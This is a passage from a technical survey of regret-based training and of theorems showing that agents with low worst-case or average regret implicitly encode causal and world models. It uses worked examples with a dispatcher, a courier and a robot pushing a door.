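Keys and Chests is the only task in which a regret-based method did worse than training on random levels. ACCEL failed there when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far but succeeded when it used the exact solver, so the failure came from the estimate.

A revealing level has many keys and few chests, so an agent seldom opens all the chests quickly by chance. The highest return seen so far then stays well below the ideal return. Suppose the ideal return on a level is 2.8, the agent now averages 1.5, and its best run ever earned 1.7. Its true regret is 1.3, but the estimate is only 0.2. An ordinary level with a true regret of 0.5 and an accurate estimate would look more urgent. (These figures are only an illustration.)

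The adversary therefore failed to select the revealing levels. ACCEL did worse than simple replay, apparently because its edits gave it more ways to fill its store with levels that only seemed to have high regret. A stronger search makes a biased regret estimate more harmful because it finds the levels where the estimate is most wrong.

Even the successful runs don't establish low worst-case regret, because the main results are average returns over revealing levels, some of which are unsolvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested one trained agent from each setting with the cheese in 122 different positions in a single maze. Some agents that did well overall still failed to reach the cheese when it was in particular squares. This test is a small search for the worst case, and it exposed failures that an average can hide.

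### When training stalls

Training can produce a poor agent even when the regret estimates are accurate and the search for high-regret levels is perfect. Some regret is irreducible because the agent lacks information, and an adversary that chooses the levels with the highest regret can keep choosing ones where the agent can't improve.

Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with the two T-shaped mazes described earlier, where no policy can have a worst-case regret below 1. They add a set of ordinary mazes, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. The agent can tell these apart from the T-shaped mazes and could learn to solve them all, but its regret in them is never more than 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the two T-shaped mazes, each half of the time, and the agent learns nothing more.

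Two agents that toss a coin in the T-shaped mazes both have a worst-case regret of 1, even if one solves every ordinary maze and the other fails in all of them. A tester who reports only worst-case regret would miss this large difference in ability.

The same problem weakens the second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues when an agent can't see which level it is in. The guarantee then loosens by the gap between the lowest attainable worst-case regret and the irreducible regret in the levels the agent meets. For the uninformed courier, the lowest worst-case regret is 1.5 deliveries an hour. If every day is normal, the irreducible regret is 0, so the theorem allows a loss of 1.5. The courier that takes the Bridge a quarter of the time loses exactly that much.

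Beukman and colleagues propose minimising regret in stages. The first stage finds a policy with the lowest worst-case regret and notes which levels the adversary used. The second stage removes those levels from the adversary's choices, keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in every situation that can arise in them, and minimises worst-case regret over the remaining levels. The process repeats until no levels remain. In the example, the agent keeps tossing its coin in the T-shaped mazes and then learns to solve the others.

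They prove that each stage leaves regret unchanged in the levels already dealt with and never raises the highest regret among the others. Regret in those other levels may still be higher than the lowest they would allow by themselves, because the policy's behaviour is already fixed in any situation that also arises in an earlier level. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, trains a new policy and a new adversary at each stage, and it clearly outperformed standard regret-based training in tasks with high irreducible regret. Continuing until the adversary has used every level is infeasible when there are many, so in practice someone has to decide when to stop.

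## What low worst-case regret reveals about an agent's causal knowledge

A thermostat controls a room well as long as nobody alters the equipment. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers what would happen if someone connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater. Whenever the temperature dropped, the thermostat would turn on the air conditioner and make the room colder still. To keep the room comfortable however its owner rewired it, a controller would have to take account of what each connection does. Richens and Everitt formalized this intuition in three theorems, which are the best-known use of worst-case regret under interventions.

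### The three theorems

The theorems concern all variables upstream of the utility, meaning those that affect it directly or through other variables. As before, the agent is a policy oracle, and the intervention set contains all mixtures of local interventions.

- If the agent's worst-case regret is zero, its policies determine the exact causal model of these variables: which ones affect which, and with what probabilities.
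- If its worst-case regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate model. For small δ, the largest possible error in each probability grows in proportion to δ. Weak causal links may be missing.
- Conversely, anyone who has the exact model can calculate a policy with zero regret for every intervention. If each probability in the model is off by at most a small ε, the regret of the calculated policy grows at most in proportion to ε.

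In the first two theorems, "determine" means that an outside observer could calculate the model from the agent's responses. The observer must know the list of variables and the agent's utility function, but has to watch only the agent's decision. The model can include variables that the agent never sees.

The calculation in the third theorem is simply to work out the expected utility of each possible decision in the changed model and choose the decision with the highest. This works for any soft intervention and for any utility that depends on the same variables. A causal model good enough for delivering parcels quickly under every change is therefore also good enough for saving fuel. Richens and Everitt suggest, more speculatively, that this might help explain how training for a narrow goal can produce general competence.

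A well-known predecessor of these theorems is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. People often summarise it as "every good controller must have a model of the system it controls". Richens and Everitt point out that the actual theorem is much weaker, because it establishes only that some optimal controller acts as a fixed function of the system's state, and that function can be trivial. The newer theorems come closer to the popular summary because they require the agent to cope with interventions.

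### What the theorems assume

The task must be unmediated, like the courier's: the agent's decision must not affect the variables that its utility depends on.

The best policy must also depend on the environment. If the Bridge were faster than the Tunnel under every possible change, a courier could have zero regret by always taking the Bridge, without knowing anything about the city.

Even then, the theorems hold only for "almost all" environments. For example, suppose one variable affects only how widely another varies around its average, and expected utility depends only on that average. Changing the first variable never changes the best decision, so an observer can't learn about it from the agent's policies. Such exceptions require an exact coincidence, so if we drew an environment's probabilities and utilities at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of drawing an exception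 would be zero. Near-coincidences are still possible, and they can make the recovered model very inaccurate.

The most demanding assumption concerns the size of the intervention set. A fully informed courier can get zero regret on the three days by following the rule "Tunnel during roadworks, otherwise Bridge", but this shows very little knowledge of the city. Mixtures require more knowledge. If roadworks occur with probability q and the day is otherwise normal, the Bridge brings 10 − 8q deliveries an hour and the Tunnel 8, so the courier has to switch routes at exactly q = 1/4. The proofs rely on switches of this kind.

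### How a switch reveals a probability

Suppose a dispatcher guesses each morning whether there will be a jam on the bridge, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A jam has probability p, which we want to find out by watching the dispatcher. We can ask the police to keep the bridge clear with probability q, and we tell the dispatcher what q is. The chance of a jam is then (1 − q)p.

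A dispatcher with zero regret guesses "jam" when this chance is above one-half and "clear" when it is below. The guess therefore changes at

q = 1 − 1/(2p).

If we raise q from zero and the guess changes at q = 2/7, then p = 1/(2(1 − q)) = 0.7. This works when p is above one-half. If p is below one-half, the dispatcher guesses "clear" from the start, so we mix in an intervention that causes a jam instead.

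A dispatcher with regret of up to δ may give the worse answer whenever the two answers' expected earnings differ by at most δ. The difference is 2(1 − q)p − 1, so the dispatcher can switch answers at any q for which this is between −δ and δ. Our estimate of p then lies between p/(1 + δ) and p/(1 − δ). For p = 0.7, the ranges are as follows.

| Regret bound δ | Value of q at the switch | Estimate of p |
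|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.286 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.250 to 0.321 | 0.667 to 0.737 |
| 0.1 | 0.214 to 0.357 | 0.636 to 0.778 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 to 0.429 | 0.583 to 0.875 |
| 0.4 | 0 to 0.571 | 0.5 to 1 |

For small δ, doubling the bound roughly doubles the width of the range. At δ = 0.4 the switch is useless as a guide to p, because the dispatcher can guess "clear" whatever q is. Even on an ordinary day, that answer earns only 0.4 less than the better one.

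The same example illustrates the converse. A dispatcher who believes that p is 0.73 when it is 0.7 gives the wrong answer only when q lies between the two corresponding switching points, 0.286 and 0.315. The two answers are nearly equally good in that range, so the dispatcher's worst-case regret is only about 0.04.

*Proof Explained for Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* goes through the argument step by step and finds three further conditions that the proof for δ above zero seems to assume. The agent must not randomise, its regret must be low for each possible observation and not just on average, and it must switch between answers without going back and forth.

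The dispatcher's wavering is not a problem, because Richens and Everitt's algorithm draws many values of q at random and counts how often the agent gives each answer. If the dispatcher wavers only while q is between 0.250 and 0.321, the share of "jam" answers also falls between those values. The condition on observations doesn't matter here either, because the dispatcher observes nothing before guessing.

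Randomising is more of a problem. With δ = 0.05, a dispatcher can guess "clear" one time in eight on an ordinary day, because that adds only 0.4/8 = 0.05 to its average regret. Its answers then don't switch cleanly at a single value of q. We can still record which answer the dispatcher gives more often at each q, but our estimate is only as good as the table's row for δ = 0.1. In this example, dropping the condition has the same effect as doubling δ.

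### Working back along a causal chain

To recover a whole model, Richens and Everitt repeat the procedure, starting from the variables that affect utility directly and working back to their causes. Suppose jams are more likely on school days because parents drive their children across the bridge. There is a jam on 90% of school days and 40% of other days. Since 60% of days are school days, the overall chance of a jam is still 0.7. We know none of these numbers, and we can't see the schools or the bridge.

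1. We have the city open the schools every day, and we vary q. The dispatcher switches at q = 0.444, so the chance of a jam on a school day is 0.9.
2. We have the city close the schools every day. The dispatcher now guesses "clear", so we mix in an intervention that causes a jam. The switch comes at q = 1/6, so the chance of a clear bridge is 0.6 and the chance of a jam is 0.4.
3. The two chances differ, so schools affect jams.
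4. We let the schools follow their usual calendar. The dispatcher switches at q = 2/7, so the overall chance of a jam is 0.7.
5. If s is the share of school days, then 0.9s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.7, which gives s = 0.6.

If something else affects whether schools open, we can hold it at each of its values in turn and repeat the last two steps. At every stage, we already know all but one of the probabilities in the equation from the earlier steps, so we can solve for the remaining one. For a variable with more than two values, the proof uses a local intervention that leaves one value alone and changes all the others to a single alternative, which again leaves one unknown. To test whether one variable directly causes another, we hold all other variables outside the chain fixed and change only the possible cause.

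Some variables, such as a traffic report on the radio, matter only because the agent observes them. For each of these, the proof involves hiding every other observation and examining how the agent's decision depends on the one that remains.

Errors grow from one step of the calculation to the next. With δ = 0.05, the estimated chance of a jam can be anywhere from 0.857 to 0.947 on school days, from 0.368 to 0.429 on other days, and from 0.667 to 0.737 overall. In the least favourable combinations, the estimated share of school days is as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.75, although the true figure is 0.6. The last step divides by the difference between the chances of a jam on the two kinds of day, which here is 0.5. If schools barely affected traffic, this difference would be close to zero, and even a tiny error would ruin the estimate. The error is still proportional to δ when δ is small enough,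 but the multiple depends on the environment and can be very large.

The recovered model may also omit weak links altogether. If our estimate of a probability is 0.72 and δ is 0.05, the true value can be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.76. Richens and Everitt add a causal link to the model only when two such ranges don't overlap. They prove that this never produces a false link, but it can miss a real one whose effect is about the size of δ. If jams occurred on 72% of school days and 68% of other days, the method could miss the effect of the schools. A dispatcher who didn't know about this effect would lose very little, so low regret is no evidence that a dispatcher knows about it.

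### Why records of normal days are not enough

An agent could know exactly how often school days and jams occur together and still have high regret after an intervention. A second city could have the same records even if school traffic had no effect on the bridge. There would be fewer jams when the schools are shut because they close on holidays, when commuters also stay at home.

Now suppose that both cities order all schools to close for a day, regardless of the calendar. In the first city the chance of a jam falls to 0.4, and the best guess is "clear". In the second it stays at 0.7, and the best guess is "jam". A dispatcher who has seen only the records can't tell which city this is. Guessing "jam" has a regret of 0.2 in the first city, and guessing "clear" has a regret of 0.4 in the second. The dispatcher minimizes worst-case regret by guessing "jam" with probability 2/3, which gives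 a worst-case regret of about 0.13.

Richens and Everitt conclude that if a training method guarantees low regret under all these interventions, its training data and built-in assumptions must be enough to identify the causal links. When they are not, no amount of more data of the same kind will help. Known limits on discovering causes from data therefore also limit how well any method can prepare an agent for changes in its environment.

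### A simulation with 1,000 environments

Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of their method on simulated agents. They motivate it with the example of a doctor who decides whether to give patients a pain-relief drug. Two diseases affect how well the drug works. Nobody can observe the diseases directly, but treatments can remove them. By applying these treatments and watching how the doctor's use of the drug changes, an observer can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

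Each of the 1,000 simulated environments had two binary hidden variables and a decision with two options. The probabilities, utilities and direction of the causal link were random. The simulated agent chose at random if the worse option was within the regret bound, and otherwise chose the better one. As a baseline, Richens and Everitt used random guessing, which gets the direction of the link right half the time.

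In the simulation, the regret bound is a share of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention. With a bound of 30%, the method still recovered the correct causal structure in about 90% of environments. For the dispatcher, a 30% bound would mean δ = 0.12, which allows estimates of p from 0.625 to 0.795. The errors in the simulation also seemed to grow less than proportionally with the bound.

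These results are better than the theorem guarantees, probably in part because the simulated agents made their mistakes at random. An agent that always erred in the same direction would mislead an observer more. The causal structure was also easy to infer, since there were only two variables and one of them always affected the other.

### Agents that affect their environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the exact result, which assumes zero regret, to agents that affect their environment. A self-driving car, for example, affects how other drivers behave because it takes up space on the road.

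*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives the example of a sprinkler controller that receives a reward if the grass is wet and a penalty for using water. The controller knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. The sprinkler and the rain both affect whether the grass is wet, so part of the controller's utility depends on a variable that the controller influences.

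Interventions can remove this complication. In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent's decision affects a variable B, which may affect a variable A, and the agent earns 1 if its decision matches A. Holding B fixed stops the decision from influencing A, which puts the agent in the same position as the dispatcher. With B held at 0, the agent switches its decision when an intervention on A has probability 2/7, so the chance that A is 0 must be 0.7. With B held at 1, the same calculation gives a chance of 0.1, and this difference shows that B affects A.

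This trick can't show how the decision affects B, because holding B fixed breaks that link. The observer therefore has to know in advance which variables the decision affects directly, what else affects those variables, and with what probabilities. This knowledge is a substantial part of the model, and the most interesting part for someone who wants to know what an agent understands about its own influence.

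The requirement is milder for tasks with many steps, where the observer needs to know in advance only the effects that occur within the same step. To find the effects on the next step, Ceriscioli and Mohan fix the agent's policy for its earlier decision and treat that decision as another variable in the environment. Two consecutive steps are enough to recover the environment's rules if those rules stay the same over time, but can be misleading if the rules change. For example, two days in the rainy season would suggest that irrigating a field has no effect on the soil, because the soil is already wet.

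A single robust agent can also be enough to recover the model of a shared environment. If the other agents follow fixed policies, an observer can treat those policies as ordinary mechanisms, work out the whole model from the robust agent's responses, and then calculate the best policies for the other agents.

The method is hard to use in practice for two reasons. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so each additional two-valued variable at least doubles it. The workshop paper also covers only agents with zero regret and describes the extension to a regret bound δ as work in progress.

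### Does the agent contain a model?

The theorems don't establish that the agent contains a causal model that it consults when it decides what to do, though the phrase "must have learned a causal model" suggests this. As Levine observes, they leave open whether the agent represents a causal model at all and, if it does, how.

The dispatcher may have only a card that reads "guess clear if q is above 2/7". We can calculate from this rule that jams have a probability of 0.7, but the dispatcher may have found the rule by trial and error and never thought about how common jams are. Expected utility theory has a similar gap. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, we can calculate a utility function that they act as if they were maximising, but this doesn't mean the person has such a function in mind.

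The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer chose to list. An observer who lists jams and school days may recover a different model from the same dispatcher than one who lists the number of cars and the day of the week, and at most one of those models can match what goes on in the dispatcher's head.

Richens and Everitt mean something precise by "learned". They call the agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to the causal model, meaning that anyone who has the policy can use it to answer every question they could answer with the model. By this definition, the rule on the card does contain the figure 0.7, because the figure can be derived from the rule, just as a circle's circumference can be calculated from its diameter.

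This answer supports the conclusion that an agent can't have low regret under all these interventions if its training gave it no way to identify the causal links. It also means that we could in principle extract a causal model from a controller whose inner workings we don't understand. But it doesn't guarantee that we would find the model by inspecting the controller, or that the agent could use the model for another purpose. For example, if someone offered the dispatcher a bet on jams at different odds, the dispatcher couldn't use the card to decide until somebody did the calculation.

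In a complicated environment, storing a causal model may well be easier than storing a separate rule for every mixture of interventions, so training might favour agents that contain one. Testing this hypothesis requires looking inside trained agents. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study of a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This is much better evidence of an internal model than low regret is, although it concerns one network and a game with simple rules.

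The observer also has to know what the agent wants. Suppose a correct guess of "jam" earns the dispatcher 2 instead of 1. The dispatcher then guesses "jam" whenever the chance of a jam is above 1/3, and a switch at q = 2/7 means that p is about 0.47, not 0.7. An observer who doesn't know the rewards can't tell which value of p is right. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, nobody can recover both an agent's goal and its model from behaviour alone, because many combinations lead to the same behaviour.

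### Recovering a model from a limited number of answers

The theorems assume that the observer can consult the agent as often as necessary and see its exact policy each time. In practice, an observer sees a limited number of individual actions. Levine, whose paper invites mathematicians to work on AI safety, lists the realistic version as an open problem. If each experiment yields one action drawn from the policy, how many experiments are needed to recover the causal links and estimate each probability to within a given error? He suggests starting with models with only two variables.

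For a dispatcher with zero regret, ten questions are enough to locate the switch to within 0.001 by repeated halving. We ask about q = 0.5, then about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Richens and Everitt's algorithm instead draws q at random and counts the answers. Its typical error is about 0.014 after 1,000 questions, and reducing this to 0.001 would take about 200,000.

If the dispatcher's regret can be as high as δ, extra questions eventually stop helping. With δ = 0.05, the dispatcher may consistently switch at q = 0.25, and we would estimate p as 0.667 however many times we asked. Halving is also risky if the dispatcher randomises, because one unlucky answer sends the search in the wrong direction. We would have to repeat each question several times.

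With more variables, the number of experiments depends on how these errors combine along each causal chain and how many settings of the other variables the observer has to try. With 20 two-valued variables, testing the causes of one in every setting of the other 19 would take more than 500,000 searches for a switch.

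## Whether the conclusions need a worst-case guarantee

A dispatcher who answers perfectly under a thousand interventions and very badly under one has high worst-case regret. Richens and Everitt's theorems therefore guarantee little about what the dispatcher has learned, although the thousand good answers are strong evidence of knowledge. Every real agent fails somewhere, so it matters whether the theorems' conclusions still hold when regret is low only on most tests, or on average. Most research on this question varies the agent's goals and leaves the environment unchanged.

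### One environment, many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue a given goal in a fixed environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

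The return on a goal is the probability of achieving it. An agent meets the bound δ up to depth n if, for every goal of at most that depth,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability that any policy reaches.

Here δ is the upper limit on normalised regret, which is the agent's shortfall from the ideal return as a share of that return. If δ is 0.1 and the ideal policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time.

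Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can calculate the environment's probabilities approximately from such an agent's choices. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door, which opens with probability P at each push. We offer the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the red button, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times
- press the green button, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

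The buttons only commit the robot to one alternative. It can't influence how often the door opens, so its only decision is which button to press. Green is the better choice when k is small, and red is better when k is large. An ideal robot switches from green to red when k reaches the median number of openings, which is about 50P, so the value of k at which it switches reveals P. This goal has depth 101, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each of the 50 pushes, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result.

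A robot with some regret can switch too early or too late. The error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075. The true leeway is smaller, as we can calculate for the door.

| δ | Values of k at which the robot can switch | Estimate of P | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
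| 0.5 | 23 to 27 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 20 to 30 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.224 |

At k = 24, for instance, green succeeds with probability 0.556 and red with probability 0.444. Pressing red would give up 20% of the attainable success, more than the 10% that δ = 0.1 allows. Even δ = 0.9 leaves a useful estimate, and its guaranteed error shrinks as goals get deeper, falling to 0.071 at depth 1,001. But at δ = 1 the formula divides by zero, so it gives no bound on the error.

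Rare outcomes are an exception. If the door opens on one push in a hundred (P = 0.01), the error at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is only guaranteed to be at most 0.015. This bound is larger than P, so the robot need not know that the door can open at all.

The goals also have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be ideal for every goal it must achieve with its next action without revealing anything about the probabilities. The same choices would also be ideal in an environment where all actions have the same effect, whatever that effect is.

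The best policy for a single objective also reveals little about the environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment and learns the best deterministic policy for one reward gains exactly n log m bits. With n = 20 states and m = 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to determine the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities. The paper does not establish how much a policy within δ of the best would reveal.

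Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments. If two features of a state change in the same time step, an agent can use their joint probabilities to plan for any goal. It doesn't need to know which causes the other until someone intervenes on one of them.

### Agents that fail completely at some goals

Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that break the bound. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action could lead to at most five states. The agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from their observations and used it to plan. The recovery program used only the agents' choices as input.

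At every training length and goal depth, the agents had a normalised regret of 1 on some goals. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about them, but the program still recovered fairly accurate probabilities. The table gives the mean error, averaged over ten agents for each training length.

| Steps of training | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 100 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
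| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Most of the error at the greater depths probably came from the agents' own models. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. For an outcome with probability 0.2, the observed frequency is then off by about 0.03 on average. After 500 steps, or about five tries each, it is off by about 0.13.

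Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest depth at which each agent's average regret stayed at or below 0.04. The mean error shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as does the theorem's limit on the error when worst-case regret is bounded.

The experiment shows that an observer can recover an agent's model even when the agent fails completely in some cases. It can't show that low average regret requires a model, because these agents were designed to have one.

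### From the largest regret to the average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that low average regret is enough for a similar conclusion, even if the agent randomises. The proof rests on a simple fact about choices between two options. Suppose the options succeed with probabilities u and v, and the agent picks the worse one with probability w. It gives up |u − v| whenever it does so, and therefore

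normalised regret = w × |u − v| / max(u, v).

Regret is the probability of choosing the wrong option times the relative loss from choosing it. If the options succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the relative loss is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 chooses wrongly about 9% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent that always chooses wrongly has a regret of only 0.04. Low regret therefore shows that an agent usually chooses correctly when one option is clearly better, but not when the options are close.

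Regret is never negative, so frequent mistakes on clear choices have to show up in the average. Suppose the two options' probabilities add up to 1, as they do for the robot's buttons, and a share q of the tests have a better option that succeeds with probability at least ½ + m. If the average regret over all tests is δ̄, the average probability of a wrong choice on those clear tests is at most

δ̄ / (q c), where c = 4m / (1 + 2m).

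This is about 0.035 when the average regret is 0.01, m = 0.2 and half of the tests are clear. One complete failure in 1,000 equally weighted tests adds just 0.001 to the average regret but raises the worst-case regret to 1.

Nayebi also calculates the estimate differently. The procedure of Richens and colleagues raises k until the robot first presses red. If the robot mistakenly presses red at k = 1, the procedure stops and estimates P as 0.01, no matter how well the robot would have answered for other values of k. Nayebi's procedure tests every k and adds up the probabilities of pressing green. With 50 pushes, one wrong answer changes the estimate by at most 1/50 = 0.02.

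For goals with N attempts, the error of this estimate, averaged over all transitions, is at most

√((1 + 2m)/(1 − 2m)) / √N + δ̄/c,

plus a term of order 1/N. We may choose any m between 0 and ½. With m = 0.2, δ̄ = 0.01 and 10,000 attempts, the two terms add up to about 0.033. With 50 attempts the first term alone is 0.22, so this guarantee is much looser than the worst-case one at the same depth.

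### What an average can hide

Average regret depends on which tests are included and how often each occurs. A forecaster in a desert can have almost no average regret by saying "no rain" every day, even if they can't tell a wet day from a dry one. For agents that see only part of their environment, Nayebi excludes such cases by requiring that each of the two answers be clearly right on some minimum share of the tests. The theorem on transition probabilities instead uses one particular choice of tests, with equal weight on every transition and every k.

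The conclusion is also only about the average error. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so if the mean error is 0.01, as many as 20 of the estimates could be completely wrong. Those errors hardly matter if the agent never needs those transitions, but one of them might be the step that unlocks the only exit.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, look for a compromise because they find a bound over all goals too demanding. They consider deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. Any such policy that is suboptimal exceeds every regret bound below 1 once the goals are deep enough, because small shortfalls multiply when a goal requires many successes. An agent that succeeds 99% as often as an optimal agent at one step succeeds only 37% as often at 100 such steps in a row, and less than 1% as often at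 500.

Their solution is to test one transition at a time, using only goals whose highest success probability depends on that transition alone, like the goals about the door. If the agent's normalised regret on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below ½, the estimate of P is off by at most

[ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P) ] / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this is about 0.008. Failures elsewhere in the environment don't affect the result.

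However, their program needs the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass, so it can check an agent's knowledge but can't discover probabilities that the tester doesn't know. Lu and colleagues tried the program in a maze with 625 cells. The agent found nearly optimal routes when they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

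In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) instead allow failures on a small share of tasks. They consider skills, such as a robot arm's skill at picking up a block with nothing on top, that work as intended in all but a share δ of the tasks drawn from some distribution. They prove that an agent with such skills must have a partial model of the world, which need not cover anything beyond those skills.

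### Agents that have to remember what changed

The robot at the door works in one building that doesn't change. Other agents move between environments without being told, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves that they can achieve low regret only if their memory distinguishes any two environments that require different actions in the same state.

Suppose that in each environment any nearly ideal policy reaches that state within T steps with probability at least ρ. Suppose also that the right actions there are worth at least g more than the wrong ones, and that no action is right in both environments. If the agent's memory on arrival has the same distribution in both, it chooses each action equally often in both. In at least one of them it must then choose wrongly at least half of the time, which costs it at least

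½ ρ γ^T g,

where γ is again the discount for each step of delay. If the agent's regret is below this threshold in both environments, its memory must distinguish them. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 10 and g = 1, the threshold is about 0.45. At a regret of 0.1, some feature of the agent's memory must be at least 78 percentage points more common in one environment than in the other.

The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. In one version the commands "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent knows which arm of the fork it must reach but not which version it is in. The success rates are averages over eight training runs.

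| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, sees states and its own actions | 0.78 |
| Short window of recent states and actions | 0.88 |
| No memory, but told the version | 1.00 |

An agent without memory could have succeeded half the time by always making the same guess. The trained agent did worse because the two versions trained it toward opposite choices, and it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Missing information therefore explains only the gap between 0.5 and 1, and a failure of training explains the shortfall below 0.5.

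A simple classifier then predicted the version from each agent's internal state. When the agents first reached the fork, its accuracy was 48%, no better than chance. When they came back after trying an arm, its accuracy was at least 97% for the agents with memory but stayed at 50% for the agent without memory.

No agent in this maze can meet the theorem's condition unless someone tells it which version it is in. The ideal policy knows the version from the start, while the agent has to guess when it first reaches the fork, and that guess alone adds at least as much regret as the threshold allows. The later visits fit the theorem's reasoning but don't test it directly.

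Telling two environments apart also takes less knowledge than modelling them. The paper proves that a program could reconstruct the effects of the agent's actions from the agent's memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the returns on a further set of goals that test single steps. For one recurrent agent, such a program mispredicted the next position at the fork 17% of the time, while always guessing the most common position was wrong 46% of the time.

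The argument about memory doesn't need a regret bound for every environment. Nayebi proves a version for average regret over pairs of histories that look the same at the latest moment. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen pair leaves the agent with the same memory and a randomly chosen test has clearly opposite right answers for the two histories. The average regret is at least qc/2, with c as before. For m = 0.2, an average regret below 0.029 therefore requires q to be below 0.1. But if one of the environments hardly ever comes up in the tests, q is small anyway, and the agent can ignore the difference with little effect on its average regret.

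### Randomising agents and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) keeps the worst-case bound over goals from Richens and colleagues but drops their assumptions that the agent never randomises and that it sees the full state of its environment.

For agents that randomise, δ has to be below ½. The probabilities of the two alternatives in the door goal add up to 1, so a robot that chooses its button by coin toss succeeds half of the time, whatever k and P are. Its normalised regret on these goals never exceeds ½, but its choices give no information about the door. When δ is below ½, the method still works, but the guarantee is looser. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and 50 pushes, the bound on the error rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

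Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. We can ask the robot to choose between a run of openings and a run of failures. If P is 0.7, an ideal robot prefers three openings in a row (probability 0.34) to one failure (0.3), and one failure to four openings in a row (0.24). These two answers place P between 0.68 and 0.73. With runs of up to about n attempts, the error shrinks like log(n)/n.

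The result for hidden states is weaker than it sounds. Even in total darkness, the robot can achieve the door goal by wandering at random until it has pushed the door 50 times, because the goal has no time limit. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and the robot may succeed without ever noticing that it has. As Cifuentes points out, the theorem holds because the goals refer to the true state of the world. If they referred only to what the robot can observe, an ideal robot in the dark could know nothing about the door. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

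Nayebi uses goals about observations. In the simplest kind, the agent bets on whether a future observation will occur after a given series of actions. These bets show which outcome is more likely but not by how much. Nayebi constructs two environments whose probabilities differ, but each bet has the same ideal answer in both.

The remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An ideal agent that expects rain with probability 0.7 prefers the bet on rain to the seven lotteries with chances up to 65%, so its estimated probability of rain is seven out of ten, or 0.7. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error of the estimate is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.001,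 the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.07.

### Where the maximum still matters

Low average regret is thus enough to show that an agent's choices contain a roughly accurate model of what its actions do, and that its memory distinguishes environments that often need different responses. Nayebi's theorems don't recover the causal links between other variables, which Richens and Everitt derived from worst-case regret under interventions.

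In the dispatcher's example, an average would be enough for those conclusions too, though it would make them less precise. Suppose we draw the probability q of clearing the bridge uniformly between 0 and 1. If a dispatcher switches answers at a distance x from the right value of q, the average regret is px², where p is the chance of a jam. With p = 0.7 and an average regret of 0.01, x can be as large as 0.12, and our estimate of p can be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.84. If the regret is at most 0.01 for every q, x is at most 0.007 and the estimate lies between 0.693 and 0.707. The error is proportional to a worst-case bound but to the square root of an average one, so an average has to be far smaller to support the same conclusion.

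To draw a conclusion about one particular transition, we need low regret on the tests of that transition, whatever the average regret on other tests. A guarantee that holds however often each test comes up requires low maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved this for their mazes.
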